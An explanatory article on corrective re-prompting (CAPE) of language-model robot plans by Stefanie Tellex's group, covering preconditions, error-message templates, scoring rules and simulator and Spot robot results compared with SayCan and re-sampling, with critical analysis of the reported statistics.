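# How Stefanie Tellex's group corrects language-model robot plans by re-prompting

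## How the method finds a failed step and asks for a correction

Corrective re-prompting repairs robot plans written by a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives (its prompt). Given the name of a household chore and one example plan, such a model usually produces a sensible list of steps, but often a robot cannot carry them out. For the chore "put away groceries", one such planner produced four steps: walk to the kitchen, walk to the fridge, open the fridge, and put the groceries in the fridge. The fourth step fails because the robot never picked up the groceries. Corrective re-prompting adds a short description of the failure to the prompt, and the model writes another step to replace the failed one.

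The groceries example comes from *Planning with Large Language Models via Corrective Re-prompting*, a paper for a 2022 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its last author, Stefanie Tellex, is a roboticist at Brown University. Shreyas Sundara Raman, Eric Rosen, Ifrah Idrees and David Paulius were also at Brown, and Vanya Cohen was at the University of Texas at Austin. Raymond Mooney, also of Texas, joined the six for a longer version, *CAPE*, for the robotics conference ICRA in May 2024. CAPE, the name the longer paper introduced for the method, is short for Corrective Actions from Precondition Errors. The longer paper also added stronger comparison systems, a larger human evaluation and trials on a real robot.

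### Skills and preconditions

Both papers assume a robot with a fixed set of skills, such as "walk to", "pick up" and "open", that it applies to objects. A skill has preconditions, which must hold before it can run. To put cereal on a shelf, for instance, the robot must be holding the cereal.

The idea of giving actions preconditions is much older than language models. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a problem solver for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. It used operators, each with a name, a precondition and a list of effects. The operator for pushing an object from one place to another, for example, required the object and the robot to be at the same starting place. The program could apply an operator only where the precondition followed from its current description of the world. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) kept this scheme in the Planning Domain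 Definition Language, a notation designed for a planning competition. One action in the manual, moving a briefcase, requires that the briefcase is at the starting place and that the destination is somewhere else.

A classical planner also uses preconditions to search. When STRIPS found a useful operator that it could not yet apply, it took on the subproblem of reaching a state where the operator would apply. CAPE uses preconditions only to test each proposed step, and relies on the language model instead of a search to come up with the repair.

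In the 2022 paper, Sundara Raman and colleagues sorted the error messages of VirtualHome, the household simulator they used, into ten types. For example, the robot may be too far from an object or have no free hand, or the object may be shut inside something. The groceries mistake is a "missing object" error, in which the robot is not holding the thing it needs. This was the most common type, making up 34.8% of all errors on average when four language models planned without feedback.

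### Two earlier planners

CAPE extends the planner that wrote the failing groceries plan. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) showed that large models could break a chore into steps with no further training, though often in words a simulator could not parse. A model might write "open TV" where the simulator accepts only "switch on TV". The researchers therefore added a second, smaller language model to translate. It turns each phrase into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares that with the embeddings of all 47,522 steps the simulator allows. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The nearest allowed step goes into the plan and back into the prompt, so that later steps follow on from wording the robot can use.

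This is open-loop planning, meaning that neither model receives information about the state of the house. Huang and colleagues likened it to asking people to write plans from imagination. They also ruled out repeated attempts because they considered this "probing the environment for privileged information". CAPE relies on that information, on the assumption that a planner can fairly use a robot's ability to notice that a step is impossible.

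SayCan, a system from Google, does take the state of the world into account. For every skill in the repertoire, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, multiplied two probabilities:

score = p(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × p(the skill succeeds from the current state)

The language model supplies the usefulness term. The feasibility term comes from a value function, an estimate that the robot learns from many attempts at the skill. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two terms, adds its description to the prompt and scores all its skills again, until "done" has the highest product. Suppose "put groceries in fridge" has a usefulness of 0.6 and a feasibility of 0.05, which gives a product of 0.03. If "pick up groceries" has a usefulness of 0.3 and a feasibility of 0.9, the robot chooses it because its product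 is higher, at 0.27.

SayCan can therefore avoid the groceries mistake, but its language model never receives a reason for a low score. Ahn and colleagues also noted that feedback comes only through the value functions at the current step, so the information needed after a failed skill may be missing. They pointed to a follow-up system, Inner Monologue, which adds success reports and scene descriptions to the prompt, so CAPE was not the first system to use language feedback. Sundara Raman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the two systems differ because Inner Monologue uses success reports to decide whether to repeat an action that failed by chance, whereas CAPE looks for a different action that removes the obstacle.

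### The loop on one task

The 2024 paper illustrates the method with the chore "Organize pantry". A program first searches a set of solved tasks for the one whose name is closest in meaning to the new one. It finds "Carry fruit to the kitchen", which has a six-step plan in which the robot walks to an apple, grabs it and puts it on the dining table. That plan goes at the top of the prompt, with the name of the new task below it.

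The planning model writes the step "Walk to pantry", and the translation model matches it to an available skill, go_to("pantry"). A check outside both language models then compares the skill's preconditions with the current state of the environment. The preconditions are met, so the step goes into the plan. "Look at pantry" and "Walk to cereal" pass in the same way.

For step 4, the planning model writes "Put cereal on pantry", which matches place("cereal", "pantry"). The robot is standing near the cereal but has not picked it up, so the check returns a precondition error. The program then builds a corrective prompt containing the steps so far, the failed step, the sentence "Error: I am not holding cereal." and an unfinished line, "A correct step would be to:". The planning model completes the line with "Grab cereal". The translation model matches this to a skill, it passes the check, and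 "Grab cereal" becomes the new step 4. The program removes the error message from the prompt and continues planning from step 5.

The loop does not restore a rejected step, so the planning model has to propose placing the cereal again for it to reach the pantry. In the groceries example, the model did something similar. After the first error, it added steps to walk to the groceries, grab them and put them in a folder, but the simulator rejected the last of these. After the second error, it added steps to walk to the pantry and leave the groceries there. The finished plan can run, although the robot opens the fridge in step 3 and puts nothing in it.

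The loop checks corrections like any other step, so they can fail too. In another plan from the 2022 paper, for "Listen to music", the robot is sitting on a couch when the planning model proposes finding the television. That step fails because the robot is not near the television. The proposed correction, walking to the television, fails because the robot is sitting down, and a second correction has it stand up. The next step takes the robot to the stereo, and the plan never returns to the television.

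The planning model's prompt does not list the robot's skills, their preconditions or the objects in the room, so the model has to infer what went wrong from the error message, the example plan and the steps already taken. The earlier steps matter for errors such as "no free hand", where a sensible correction depends on what the robot has picked up. Leaving out the preconditions keeps the prompt short, however many skills the robot has. However, somebody must write the preconditions beforehand, which the authors list among the method's limitations.

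### Three levels of error message

Robots differ in how much they can report about a failure, so Tellex's group tested three templates. The two papers use different names for the levels.

| Level (2022 name) | Template | What the robot must be able to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Success only (notion) | "Task Failed" | That the step cannot run |
| Implicit cause (inference) | "I cannot [action] [object]" | That the step cannot run; the action and object come from the step itself |
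| Explicit cause (cause) | "I cannot [action] [object] because [unmet precondition]" | Which precondition the current state violates |

The pantry message, "I am not holding cereal", is a shortened explicit cause that gives only the reason. With an implicit cause, the prompt would include only that the robot cannot put the cereal, and the model would have to infer why. With success only, the message would not even restate the action, although the failed step would still appear just above it in the prompt.

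In practice, the last column separates the levels. A robot looking at a cluttered table may be able to judge whether it can pick up a cup without being able to name the obstacle. It can then send either of the two vaguer messages. To give an explicit cause, it needs a model of each skill's preconditions and a way to test them one by one. Sundara Raman and colleagues point out that simulators commonly supply such explanations. VirtualHome, for instance, returns an error message saying that a character "is not close to" a table. Planning systems in the tradition of STRIPS and PDDL hold the same information in symbolic form, which takes little work to turn into a sentence.

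The 2024 paper also compares corrective prompts with and without example corrections. The few-shot versions include three examples, each pairing a precondition error with a step that resolves it. The zero-shot versions omit these but still include the one example plan at the top, so "zero-shot" refers only to examples of corrections.

### Scoring a match

The translation step can make a wrong choice without any precondition error. The planning model writes several candidate phrasings of the next step, and each phrasing resembles many available skills to some degree. The program has to pick one pair of phrasing and skill. The choice depends on C, the cosine similarity between the phrasing and the skill, and P, the mean log-probability of the phrasing. P is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities that the planning model gave the phrasing's tokens (words or pieces of words). It is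 0 if every token had a probability of 1 and grows more negative as the wording becomes less likely.

Huang and colleagues added the two with a weight β, scoring each pair as C + βP. If the best score fell below a fixed cut-off, planning stopped. Sundara Raman and colleagues found two faults in this rule. With a small β, a close match in meaning can win even if the planning model thought the phrasing unlikely. With a large β, a likely phrasing can win even if it hardly resembles the chosen skill. Both lead to mistranslated steps. P also has no lower limit, which makes it hard to choose a sensible cut-off. They proposed a product instead:

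score = ((C + 1) / 2) · exp(P)

The first factor rescales the cosine similarity from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. The second exponentiates the mean log-probability, which gives the geometric mean of the phrase's token probabilities. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1 and is high only when both factors are high.

In an invented example, candidate A is an unlikely phrasing that closely matches a skill, and candidate B is a likely phrasing that matches less closely.

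| Invented candidate | C | P | Old rule, β = 0.1 | Old rule, β = 0.3 | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −1.2 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The old rule picks A until β passes about 0.22 and B after that, so the robot's next step depends on a setting that someone tuned in advance. The new rule has no such setting and picks B by a wide margin.

The new rule is not neutral between the two quantities, though. The planning model's confidence in its own wording decides between A and B, because their rescaled similarities are close, at 0.95 and 0.85, while exp(P) is 0.30 for A and 0.74 for B. More generally, taking logarithms turns the rule into log((C + 1)/2) + P, which gives P a fixed weight of one. Experiments would have to show whether this is a better balance, and the group tried the new rule only in combination with explicit causes. Every other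 version of CAPE uses the old sum.

### Re-sampling and SayCan as rivals

A corrected plan might be better only because the planning model got another try. To separate this from the effect of the error message, the group built a re-sampling planner. When a step fails, this planner tries the next-best matches, ranked by the original score, until it finds one that can run, and it stops planning if none can. It adds no error text to the prompt. On the groceries task, it replaced the impossible fourth step with finding some food, then added a step to grab the food and ended the plan. Every step in that plan can run, but the groceries are still in the robot's hand at the end.

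SayCan was harder to set up as a rival. It scores every skill at every step, and VirtualHome has more than 50,000 combinations of action and object. Sundara Raman and colleagues therefore had the planning model write a draft step first. They then scored only the 500 combinations closest to it in meaning, plus up to 1,000 more that involve the same objects. (CAPE's translation model also compares each phrase with the whole repertoire, but it can compute the embeddings of the skills once, in advance.)

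They also replaced SayCan's learned value functions with VirtualHome's own precondition checks, which never err. This "perfect" SayCan uses the same checks as CAPE with explicit causes, but only to rule out skills, while CAPE also tells the language model why a step failed. Comparing the two is therefore a fairly direct test of how much the explanation helps.

A "noisy" version of SayCan gets the result of a check wrong 6% of the time. The figure comes from the original SayCan experiments, where 16% of plans failed and value functions caused 35% of the errors. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of whole tasks that failed because of a wrong feasibility estimate. The noisy version applies that rate to each check instead, so with up to 1,500 skills to score, about 90 could be wrong at every step. This handicaps SayCan much more than the original error rate would, so the perfect version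 is the fairer comparison.

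## Simulator tests of whether corrected plans can be carried out

Most of the evidence on corrective re-prompting comes from VirtualHome, which Xavier Puig and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has seven home scenes, 1,120 different objects and 22 basic actions, such as walking, grabbing and opening. A plan in VirtualHome is a short program with one action and its objects on each line. The simulator runs the lines in order and updates the state of the objects as it goes, such as changing a fridge from closed to open.

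In 2022, Sundara Raman and colleagues tested their planners on the same 88 household tasks that Huang and colleagues had used, and drew example plans for the prompt from another 204 tasks. In 2024 they tested on 100 tasks. Objects and their starting states differ between scenes, so a plan that works in one home may fail in another. Each planner therefore wrote a separate plan for every task in every scene, for a total of 616 plans per planner in 2022 and 700 in 2024. Both studies planned with OpenAI's davinci-instruct, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the comparisons between planners are more informative today than the absolute scores.

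Executability is the share of plans in which the simulator can carry out every step. Because one bad step fails a whole plan, only 72.52% of open-loop plans ran from start to finish in the 2024 tests, even though 87.72% of the steps in a plan could run on average. Executability also doesn't measure whether a plan achieves its task. For "Prepare pot of boiling water", the re-sampling planner wrote three steps: find the stove, find the pot and turn to the stove. This plan counts as executable if the simulator accepts all three steps, even though they don't boil any water.

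### Extra attempts and error messages

The re-sampling planner gets extra attempts but no error messages, so if CAPE does better than re-sampling, the messages are the likely reason.

| Planner | Executability, 2022 | Corrections per plan, 2022 | Executability, 2024 | Corrections per plan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop planning | 78.35% | – | 72.52% | – |
| Re-sampling | 96.59% | 4.08 | 76.43% | 7.67 |
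| CAPE, success only | 96.27% | 0.50 | 97.57% | 1.08 |
| CAPE, implicit cause | 96.45% | 0.53 | 97.86% | 0.93 |
| CAPE, explicit cause | 98.86% | 0.29 | 98.29% | 0.72 |
| CAPE, explicit cause, new scoring rule | 97.73% | 0.90 | 98.57% | 1.31 |
| CAPE, few-shot explicit cause | – | – | 98.57% | 0.89 |
| CAPE, few-shot explicit cause, new scoring rule | – | – | 96.29% | 1.82 |
| SayCan, perfect | – | – | 100% | – |
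| SayCan, noisy | – | – | 97.33% | – |

In 2022, extra attempts accounted for most of the improvement. Re-sampling raised executability by 18 points over open-loop planning, and CAPE with explicit causes added only 2 more. With the two vaguer messages, CAPE scored slightly below re-sampling. The group ran the open-loop planner three times and found a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so a lead of 2 points could be partly luck. The planners differed much more in the number of corrections, with 4.08 per plan for re-sampling and 0.29 for CAPE with explicit causes. However, each correction takes less computation with re-sampling, which moves to the next candidate on a list, than with CAPE, which calls the language model again.

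By 2024, the lead of CAPE with explicit causes over re-sampling had grown to 22 points. CAPE scored about the same as before, but re-sampling dropped from 96.59% to 76.43%, not far above open-loop planning. Sundara Raman and colleagues do not explain the drop.

The sampling settings do not explain why re-sampling scored lower in the later work. In 2022 the group tried re-sampling at several values of temperature, which controls how varied the model's wording is, and presence penalty, which discourages repetition. Scores ranged from 93.5% to 96.6%. Sundara Raman and colleagues report a similar search in a longer preprint of the 2024 paper, with scores from 74.2% to 77.2%. With both settings at 0.5, re-sampling scored 96.59% in the earlier search and 76.43% in the later one.

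Adding 12 tasks would not be enough to explain the drop either. If the 100 tasks included the original 88, with unchanged results, and re-sampling failed on the other 12 in every scene, it would still have scored 85%. The open-loop score also fell, by 6 points, so the 2024 tasks may well have been harder, but that leaves most of the drop unexplained. One possible explanation is that the group changed how it scored plans that stopped early. When re-sampling runs out of candidates, the unfinished plan could count either as a short plan that runs or as a failure.

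In CAPE (2024), the wording of the message made little difference to whether plans could run. When the message was only "Task Failed", 683 of the 700 plans ran, compared with 688 when it gave a full explanation. However, the full explanation cut the number of corrections per plan by a third.

If such an uninformative message works nearly as well as a full explanation, the large lead over re-sampling in 2024 may have another cause. The re-sampling planner tries candidates the model has already written for that step. If the robot is not holding the groceries, those candidates may all involve putting the groceries somewhere, in which case they will all fail. CAPE instead prompts the model to write a new candidate, with the failed step in the prompt. Prompting for new candidates without any error message would separate the effect of a new request from that of the error text, but the group did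 not test this.

SayCan with perfect feasibility knowledge reached 100% executability because it only chooses steps that the simulator will accept. Executability is therefore no reason to prefer CAPE to SayCan, but the amount of computation may be. SayCan scores up to 1,500 skills at every step, or about 11,000 for a plan of average length. CAPE with explicit causes needs roughly nine requests to the planning model for a whole plan.

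### Errors resolved and unresolved

For the 2024 paper, Sundara Raman and colleagues also counted individual errors. They called an error resolved if the plan reached the next step before another error occurred. In the "Listen to music" plan, the error of being too far from the television would count as unresolved because a second error followed at the same step. The error of sitting down would count as resolved. A plan can therefore run to the end even if it contains unresolved errors.

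| Planner, 2024 | Resolved | Unresolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-sampling | 202 | 5,168 | 4% |
| CAPE, success only | 191 | 553 | 26% |
| CAPE, implicit cause | 217 | 436 | 33% |
| CAPE, explicit cause | 214 | 292 | 42% |
| CAPE, explicit cause, new scoring rule | 356 | 558 | 39% |
| CAPE, few-shot explicit cause | 396 | 225 | 64% |
| CAPE, few-shot explicit cause, new scoring rule | 474 | 797 | 37% |

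The very poor figures for re-sampling exaggerate its weakness. For every planner, the total number of errors is close to its corrections per plan multiplied by 700, so each rejected candidate apparently counts as a new error. When re-sampling gets stuck on one step and tries a long list of candidates, a single obstacle can add dozens of unresolved errors. Re-sampling resolved 202 errors in all, about as many as the zero-shot versions of CAPE that used the old scoring rule.

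The versions of CAPE are easier to compare with one another, since they all respond to an error by asking the model for a new step. Among them, the content of the message does seem to matter. The share of resolved errors rose with each more detailed message, and adding three example corrections raised it again, to 64%. No other version resolved more than half of its errors. The new scoring rule lowered this share in the few-shot version, where it roughly doubled the number of errors, from 621 to 1,271, and most of the additional ones went unresolved.

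The authors sorted VirtualHome's errors into 22 types (the 2022 paper had ten broader ones) and four levels of difficulty:

- Level 1 errors need little or no correction. The door the robot is trying to open may already be open, or the robot may only have to stand up.
- Level 2 errors take one step to fix, such as turning to face the television.
- Level 3 errors can take several steps. To pick up a missing object, the robot may first have to walk to it and put down something else.
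- Level 4 errors need a longer plan and have no obvious solution. Examples are a table with too many things on it and a robot with no free hand.

Level 3 errors were the most common. One of them, not holding the required object, caused 51% of the 192 errors in open-loop plans. Another 14.6% were empty plans, where the model produced no usable step, and 10.9% occurred because the robot was sitting. Level 4 errors were rarer, but they made up 23% of the errors that few-shot CAPE with the old scoring rule failed to resolve.

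An explanation was apparently enough for simple mistakes, while longer repairs also required examples. With success only, about 270 of the 553 unresolved errors were at level 1, all of a single type. With explicit causes, there were none at that level. The paper doesn't name the type, but a likely candidate is sitting down when an action requires standing, since "Task Failed" doesn't indicate that the robot needs to get up. At level 3, explanations did not reduce the number of unresolved errors, which was about 240 with success only and 270 with explicit causes. It fell to about 160 when the prompt also included the three example corrections.

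Some tasks were difficult because they rested on false assumptions about the home. The open-loop planner failed at "Keep cats inside while door is open" because the door was closed at the start. "Push all chairs in" requires no action because every chair in VirtualHome starts under a table, but a planner without feedback cannot find this out.

### Other experiments on the content of feedback

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) of Arizona State University tested more directly whether language models use the reasons for a failure. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it must color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld is a classic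 planning problem about stacking blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic but disguises the names, so that an action called "succumb", for example, requires a condition called "pain".

An external program checked every answer without error. After a wrong answer, GPT-4 received one of three kinds of feedback: only that the answer was wrong, the first error in it, or all the errors. It had up to 15 rounds, with its earlier attempts still in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers sent the original prompt 15 or 25 times, with no feedback and no record of earlier attempts, and counted a problem as solved if the checker accepted any of the answers.

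| Problems solved | Single attempt | Yes/no feedback | First error | All errors | 15 plain attempts | 25 plain attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that much of the improvement comes simply from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. The graph coloring results support this, since 15 plain attempts did as well as any kind of feedback. In the Game of 24, feedback did better than 15 plain attempts but no better than 25.

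The Blocksworld results are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when it was told the first error, 60% when it was told only that it was wrong, and 72% with 25 plain attempts. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found a smaller gap in the same direction, also for GPT-4 in Blocksworld. It solved 74% with yes/no feedback and 86% with either kind of detailed feedback. They described the influence of the extra detail as minimal, and with 50 problems per condition the difference was only six problems. The larger gap in the later study makes chance a less convincing explanation.

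Of the four domains, Blocksworld is the most like CAPE's household tasks. The actions are familiar, and the feedback identifies an unmet precondition in ordinary words. Detailed feedback did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, where the words no longer fit the actions. An explanation may be useful mainly when the model already has some knowledge of the situation, such as having to pick something up before putting it down. The evidence for this is thin because GPT-4 solved very few Mystery Blocksworld problems under any condition.

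The graph-coloring experiments support CAPE's use of a check outside the language model. When GPT-4 had to judge its own colorings and try again, it solved 2% of the problems, compared with 16% when it made a single attempt. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings.

These experiments differ from step-by-step repair in two important ways. GPT-4 wrote a complete new answer in every round, whereas CAPE replaces only the failed step. The external program also checked whether an answer solved the problem. With such a checker, one correct answer in 15 attempts is enough. CAPE checks only preconditions, not whether the pantry is organized, so repeated sampling with its check would stop at the first plan that runs, even if that plan doesn't do the chore.

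Researchers can also use a checker's feedback to train a model. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) introduced PDDL-INSTRUCT, in which a model writes out the state of the world before and after each action and a validator checks each transition. The researchers tried both yes/no feedback and feedback that names the failed preconditions or wrong effects, and expected the detailed kind to produce better planners. Their trained models produced valid plans up to 94% of the time on standard benchmarks, an improvement of 66 percentage points over the baseline. That improvement also includes the effect of training on worked reasoning, so it does not measure the value of detailed feedback alone.

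In one experiment with a more recent model, retrying with feedback worked less well than retrying from the original prompt. Isume, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt2Craft*, had OpenAI's o4-mini design simple objects, such as hammers and trucks, from a stock of blocks and cylinders. The model worked from 800 images, and a program checked each design for format errors, colliding parts and performance in a physics simulation. On the first attempt, 63.4% of the designs passed. With up to two retries, the figure rose to 85.0% when the model started again from the original prompt and to 77.1% when the retries included the reason for the failure.

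The two conditions allowed different numbers of retries, though. Most failures came from colliding parts, and for these the model had two more attempts without feedback but only one with it. Isume and colleagues acknowledge this difference and also suspect that a model tends to make only minor changes once it has proposed a faulty design. CAPE may be less prone to that problem because it asks for a single new step and removes the error message once a correction has passed the check.

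## Human judgements and robot trials of whether plans do the task

A plan can pass every precondition check and still not do the chore. For "Prepare pot of boiling water", CAPE's sample plan from 2022 starts with the same three steps as the re-sampling planner's, then switches on the stove. The planning model next generates a step to put the pot on the stove, which fails because the robot isn't holding the pot. After the error message, the model generates "Find pot", and the plan ends. Every step in the plan can run, but it leaves the stove on with nothing on it and never involves water. Huang and colleagues had given a more extreme example, a perfectly executable program that has the robot wander around the house.

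VirtualHome has no test for whether an open-ended chore is done. Researchers have tried two automatic substitutes, neither very good. The first measures how much a plan's steps overlap with those of a human-written plan. There are many ways to do a chore, and when Huang and colleagues compared different people's plans for the same task, the overlap never exceeded 49%. The second compares the final state of the house with its state after a human-written plan. In 2022 every planner scored above 99% on this measure, presumably because any plan leaves most objects in a house untouched. The main evidence is therefore correctness, the share of plans that people say accomplish the task.

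### The judges

In 2022, four experimenters marked plans as correct or incorrect. They judged whether the steps could hypothetically accomplish the task, regardless of whether the simulator would accept them. Sundara Raman and colleagues do not mention whether the experimenters knew which planner had written each plan. To guard against bias, Huang and colleagues had shown plans in random order to ten annotators from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who did not know where each plan came from.

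For the 2024 paper, the group recruited judges through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Five people judged each plan for about half of the tasks, with the home chosen at random. They saw a plan only up to the point where it stopped being executable, so the 2024 scores already penalize plans that cannot run. If an open-loop plan failed at step 3, for example, they judged it on the first two steps.

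Even when people wrote the plans, using VirtualHome's limited set of actions, Huang and colleagues' annotators accepted only 70% of them. One human plan for "Change sheets and pillow cases" consists of finding a pillow, turning to it, looking at it and grabbing it. The same annotators accepted 66% of the open-loop plans that GPT-3 wrote. In 2022 the four experimenters accepted 46% of the plans from nearly the same planner. They may have been stricter, so it is safer to compare plans within a study than between studies.

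### Correctness in VirtualHome

| Planner | 2022, ignoring executability | 2022, counting only executable plans | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop planning | 46.12% | 36.08% | 38.15% |
| Re-sampling | 28.69% | 28.69% | 38.89% |
| SayCan, perfect | – | – | 28.89% |
| SayCan, noisy | – | – | 22.59% |
| CAPE, success only | 30.11% | 30.11% | 41.11% |
| CAPE, implicit cause | 30.40% | 30.40% | 42.22% |
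| CAPE, explicit cause | 41.76% | 41.76% | 42.59% |
| CAPE, explicit cause, new scoring rule | 41.76% | 41.76% | 48.52% |
| CAPE, few-shot explicit cause | – | – | 47.04% |
| CAPE, few-shot explicit cause, new scoring rule | – | – | 49.63% |

Open-loop planning scored highest in 2022 when the judges ignored executability, but more than a fifth of its plans could not run. When only executable plans counted, its score fell to 36.08%, below the 41.76% for CAPE with explicit causes.

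Re-sampling and the two vaguer versions of CAPE scored below open-loop planning even on the stricter measure. Re-sampling made more plans executable but lowered correctness by 7 points. A step the robot can execute may have little to do with the chore. For "Receive credit card", the re-sampling planner sent the robot to the home office to find a chair and sit on it. With CAPE, the robot opened a cabinet there and picked up the card.

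The 2022 results also suggest that explaining the cause of an error matters more for correctness than for executability. Plans ran about equally often with all three error messages, but correctness was 42% with explicit causes and only 30% with the vaguer messages. In the 2024 results this difference almost disappeared, with correctness between 41% and 43% for the same three versions. Sundara Raman and colleagues concluded in 2024 that more specific error messages improve performance, but their correctness scores in VirtualHome offer little support for that.

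Some numbers in the introduction of the 2022 paper do not match its tables. CAPE's lead over re-sampling in correctness is 12.22 points in the introduction but 13.07 points in the table. The correctness of all the re-prompting versions is 20–21% in the introduction but between 30% and 42% in the table. The lower range is close to their scores for overlap with human-written plans, 20.2% to 21.5%, so it may come from the wrong column. The discussion of the results uses the same figures as the table.

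In the abstract of the 2024 paper, the group reports that CAPE raised correctness to 49.63%, from 28.89% with SayCan. Those figures match the table, but SayCan was the weakest baseline on this measure. CAPE's best version beat the strongest baseline, re-sampling, by 10.7 points. On the project's website, Sundara Raman and colleagues claim a gain of about 20% over "the best baselines", which fits only the comparison with SayCan.

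Making plans executable did surprisingly little for correctness. With explicit causes and no example corrections, CAPE produced about 26 more executable plans per hundred than open-loop planning, but only about four more that the judges accepted. Most of the repaired plans apparently still didn't do the chore. The three example corrections and the new scoring rule each raised correctness by another 4 to 6 points and left executability almost unchanged.

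SayCan's low score is surprising because it did well in its original trials. Ahn and colleagues tested it on 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen, and at least two of three raters approved its plan for 84% of them. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and designed the instructions for a robot with a small set of kitchen skills. The version in the CAPE experiments had to use an older OpenAI model and work with VirtualHome's far larger set of skills.

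Sundara Raman and colleagues also blame how SayCan chooses steps. Its feasibility term rules out most actions, and the remaining action that the language model rates most likely may not help remove the obstacle. The action that would remove it may be feasible but rated too unlikely to be chosen.

### Agreement between judges

Both papers report Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It is defined as

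κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the average share of pairs of judges who give a plan the same verdict, and Pₑ is the share expected if they answered at random with the same overall proportion of "correct" verdicts. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

In 2022 the judges accepted 41.76% of CAPE's explicit-cause plans under either scoring rule. Two people accepting plans at random at that rate would agree 51% of the time (0.4176² + 0.5824²). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.65 with the old rule and 0.94 with the new one, equivalent to actual agreement of about 83% and 97%. Sundara Raman and colleagues took the higher agreement as a sign that the new rule makes the planner produce correct plans more consistently.

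That result did not hold up in 2024, when the new rule lowered kappa from 0.45 to 0.35 without example corrections and from 0.41 to 0.39 with them. Kappa measures how much judges agree about a plan, and they can also agree that a plan is plainly wrong. They may disagree about a plan that is partly right, such as CAPE's plan for "Get glass of milk", which ends with the robot holding milk but no glass.

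Neither paper reports how many judgements the group collected, but the scores allow an estimate. Every 2024 score in VirtualHome corresponds to a whole number of judgements out of 270, which would be five judges for each of 54 plans. The 2022 scores for re-sampling and CAPE fit 352 judgements, or four judges for each of 88 tasks. If these totals are right, "success only" and "implicit cause" differed by one judgement in 2022, and all three zero-shot versions with the old scoring rule were within four judgements of each other in 2024.

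If the 270 judgements were independent, the difference between two planners would have a standard error of about 4 points. A difference of less than two standard errors could easily arise by chance. But judges of the same plan tend to agree, so five verdicts on one plan give less information than five verdicts on different plans. At a kappa of 0.4, the standard error rises to roughly 7 points. It would be somewhat smaller if every planner faced the same tasks.

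By this rough estimate, CAPE's best version is very likely better than SayCan in VirtualHome. Its 10.7-point lead over re-sampling is promising but not conclusive, and the effects of the example corrections and the new scoring rule are too small to distinguish from chance.

### Trials on a robot

For the 2024 paper, the group also tried CAPE on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with one arm. The six tasks were to prepare for a run on a warm day, put the phone on the nightstand, iron a shirt, put mail in storage, organize the pantry and put away groceries. Each planner attempted all six in both a laboratory and a kitchen, for a total of 12 plans.

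Spot had 14 skills, including standing up, walking to something, picking it up and putting it down. Each place contained nine objects on average, and the system recorded five attributes for each object, such as its location and whether it was open, switched on or in the robot's grip. The precondition checks compared a proposed skill with this record. Spot also had a map made from camera images and waypoints. Two vision-language models, CLIP and CLIPSeg, found places to walk to and objects to grasp on this map.

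In the group's example, the robot Spot has to prepare for a run. The planning model first proposes walking to the shoes, and the check returns "I am sitting down." The model then proposes standing up, after which Spot can walk to the shoes. At step 8 the model proposes picking up an energy drink, but Spot's only gripper already holds a cap. The model tries to correct this by putting the cap on the door, which fails because Spot isn't near the door, so it then proposes walking there. Sundara Raman and colleagues report that Spot completed the task.

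The fourth column below gives the number of "correct" judgements that would produce each score if five people judged each of the 12 plans. These numbers are again calculated from the published percentages.

| Planner, on Spot | Executable | Correct | Judgements out of 60 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop planning | 41.64% | 16.67% | 10 | 0.28 |
| Re-sampling | 75.00% | 13.33% | 8 | 0.71 |
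| SayCan, perfect | 83.33% | 28.33% | 17 | 0.26 |
| SayCan, noisy | 66.67% | 16.67% | 10 | 0.22 |
| CAPE, success only | 75.00% | 18.33% | 11 | 0.28 |
| CAPE, implicit cause | 75.00% | 20.00% | 12 | 0.32 |
| CAPE, explicit cause | 100% | 31.67% | 19 | 0.11 |
| CAPE, explicit cause, new scoring rule | 100% | 23.33% | 14 | 0.12 |
| CAPE, few-shot explicit cause | 100% | 45.00% | 27 | 0.23 |
| CAPE, few-shot explicit cause, new scoring rule | 100% | 50.00% | 30 | 0.12 |

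The abstract reports a 76.49% improvement in correctness over SayCan on Spot. This is a relative gain, from 28.33% to 50%. The absolute gain is 21.67 points, or 13 of 60 judgements. SayCan was the strongest rival on Spot, so the comparison is fairer than the one in VirtualHome. But with only 12 plans per planner, a score would move by more than 8 points if all five judges changed their verdicts on a single plan.

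The judges also often disagreed about the best version's plans. The kappa of 0.12 for these plans means that two judges would give the same verdict about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if they flipped coins. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the plans clearly worked.

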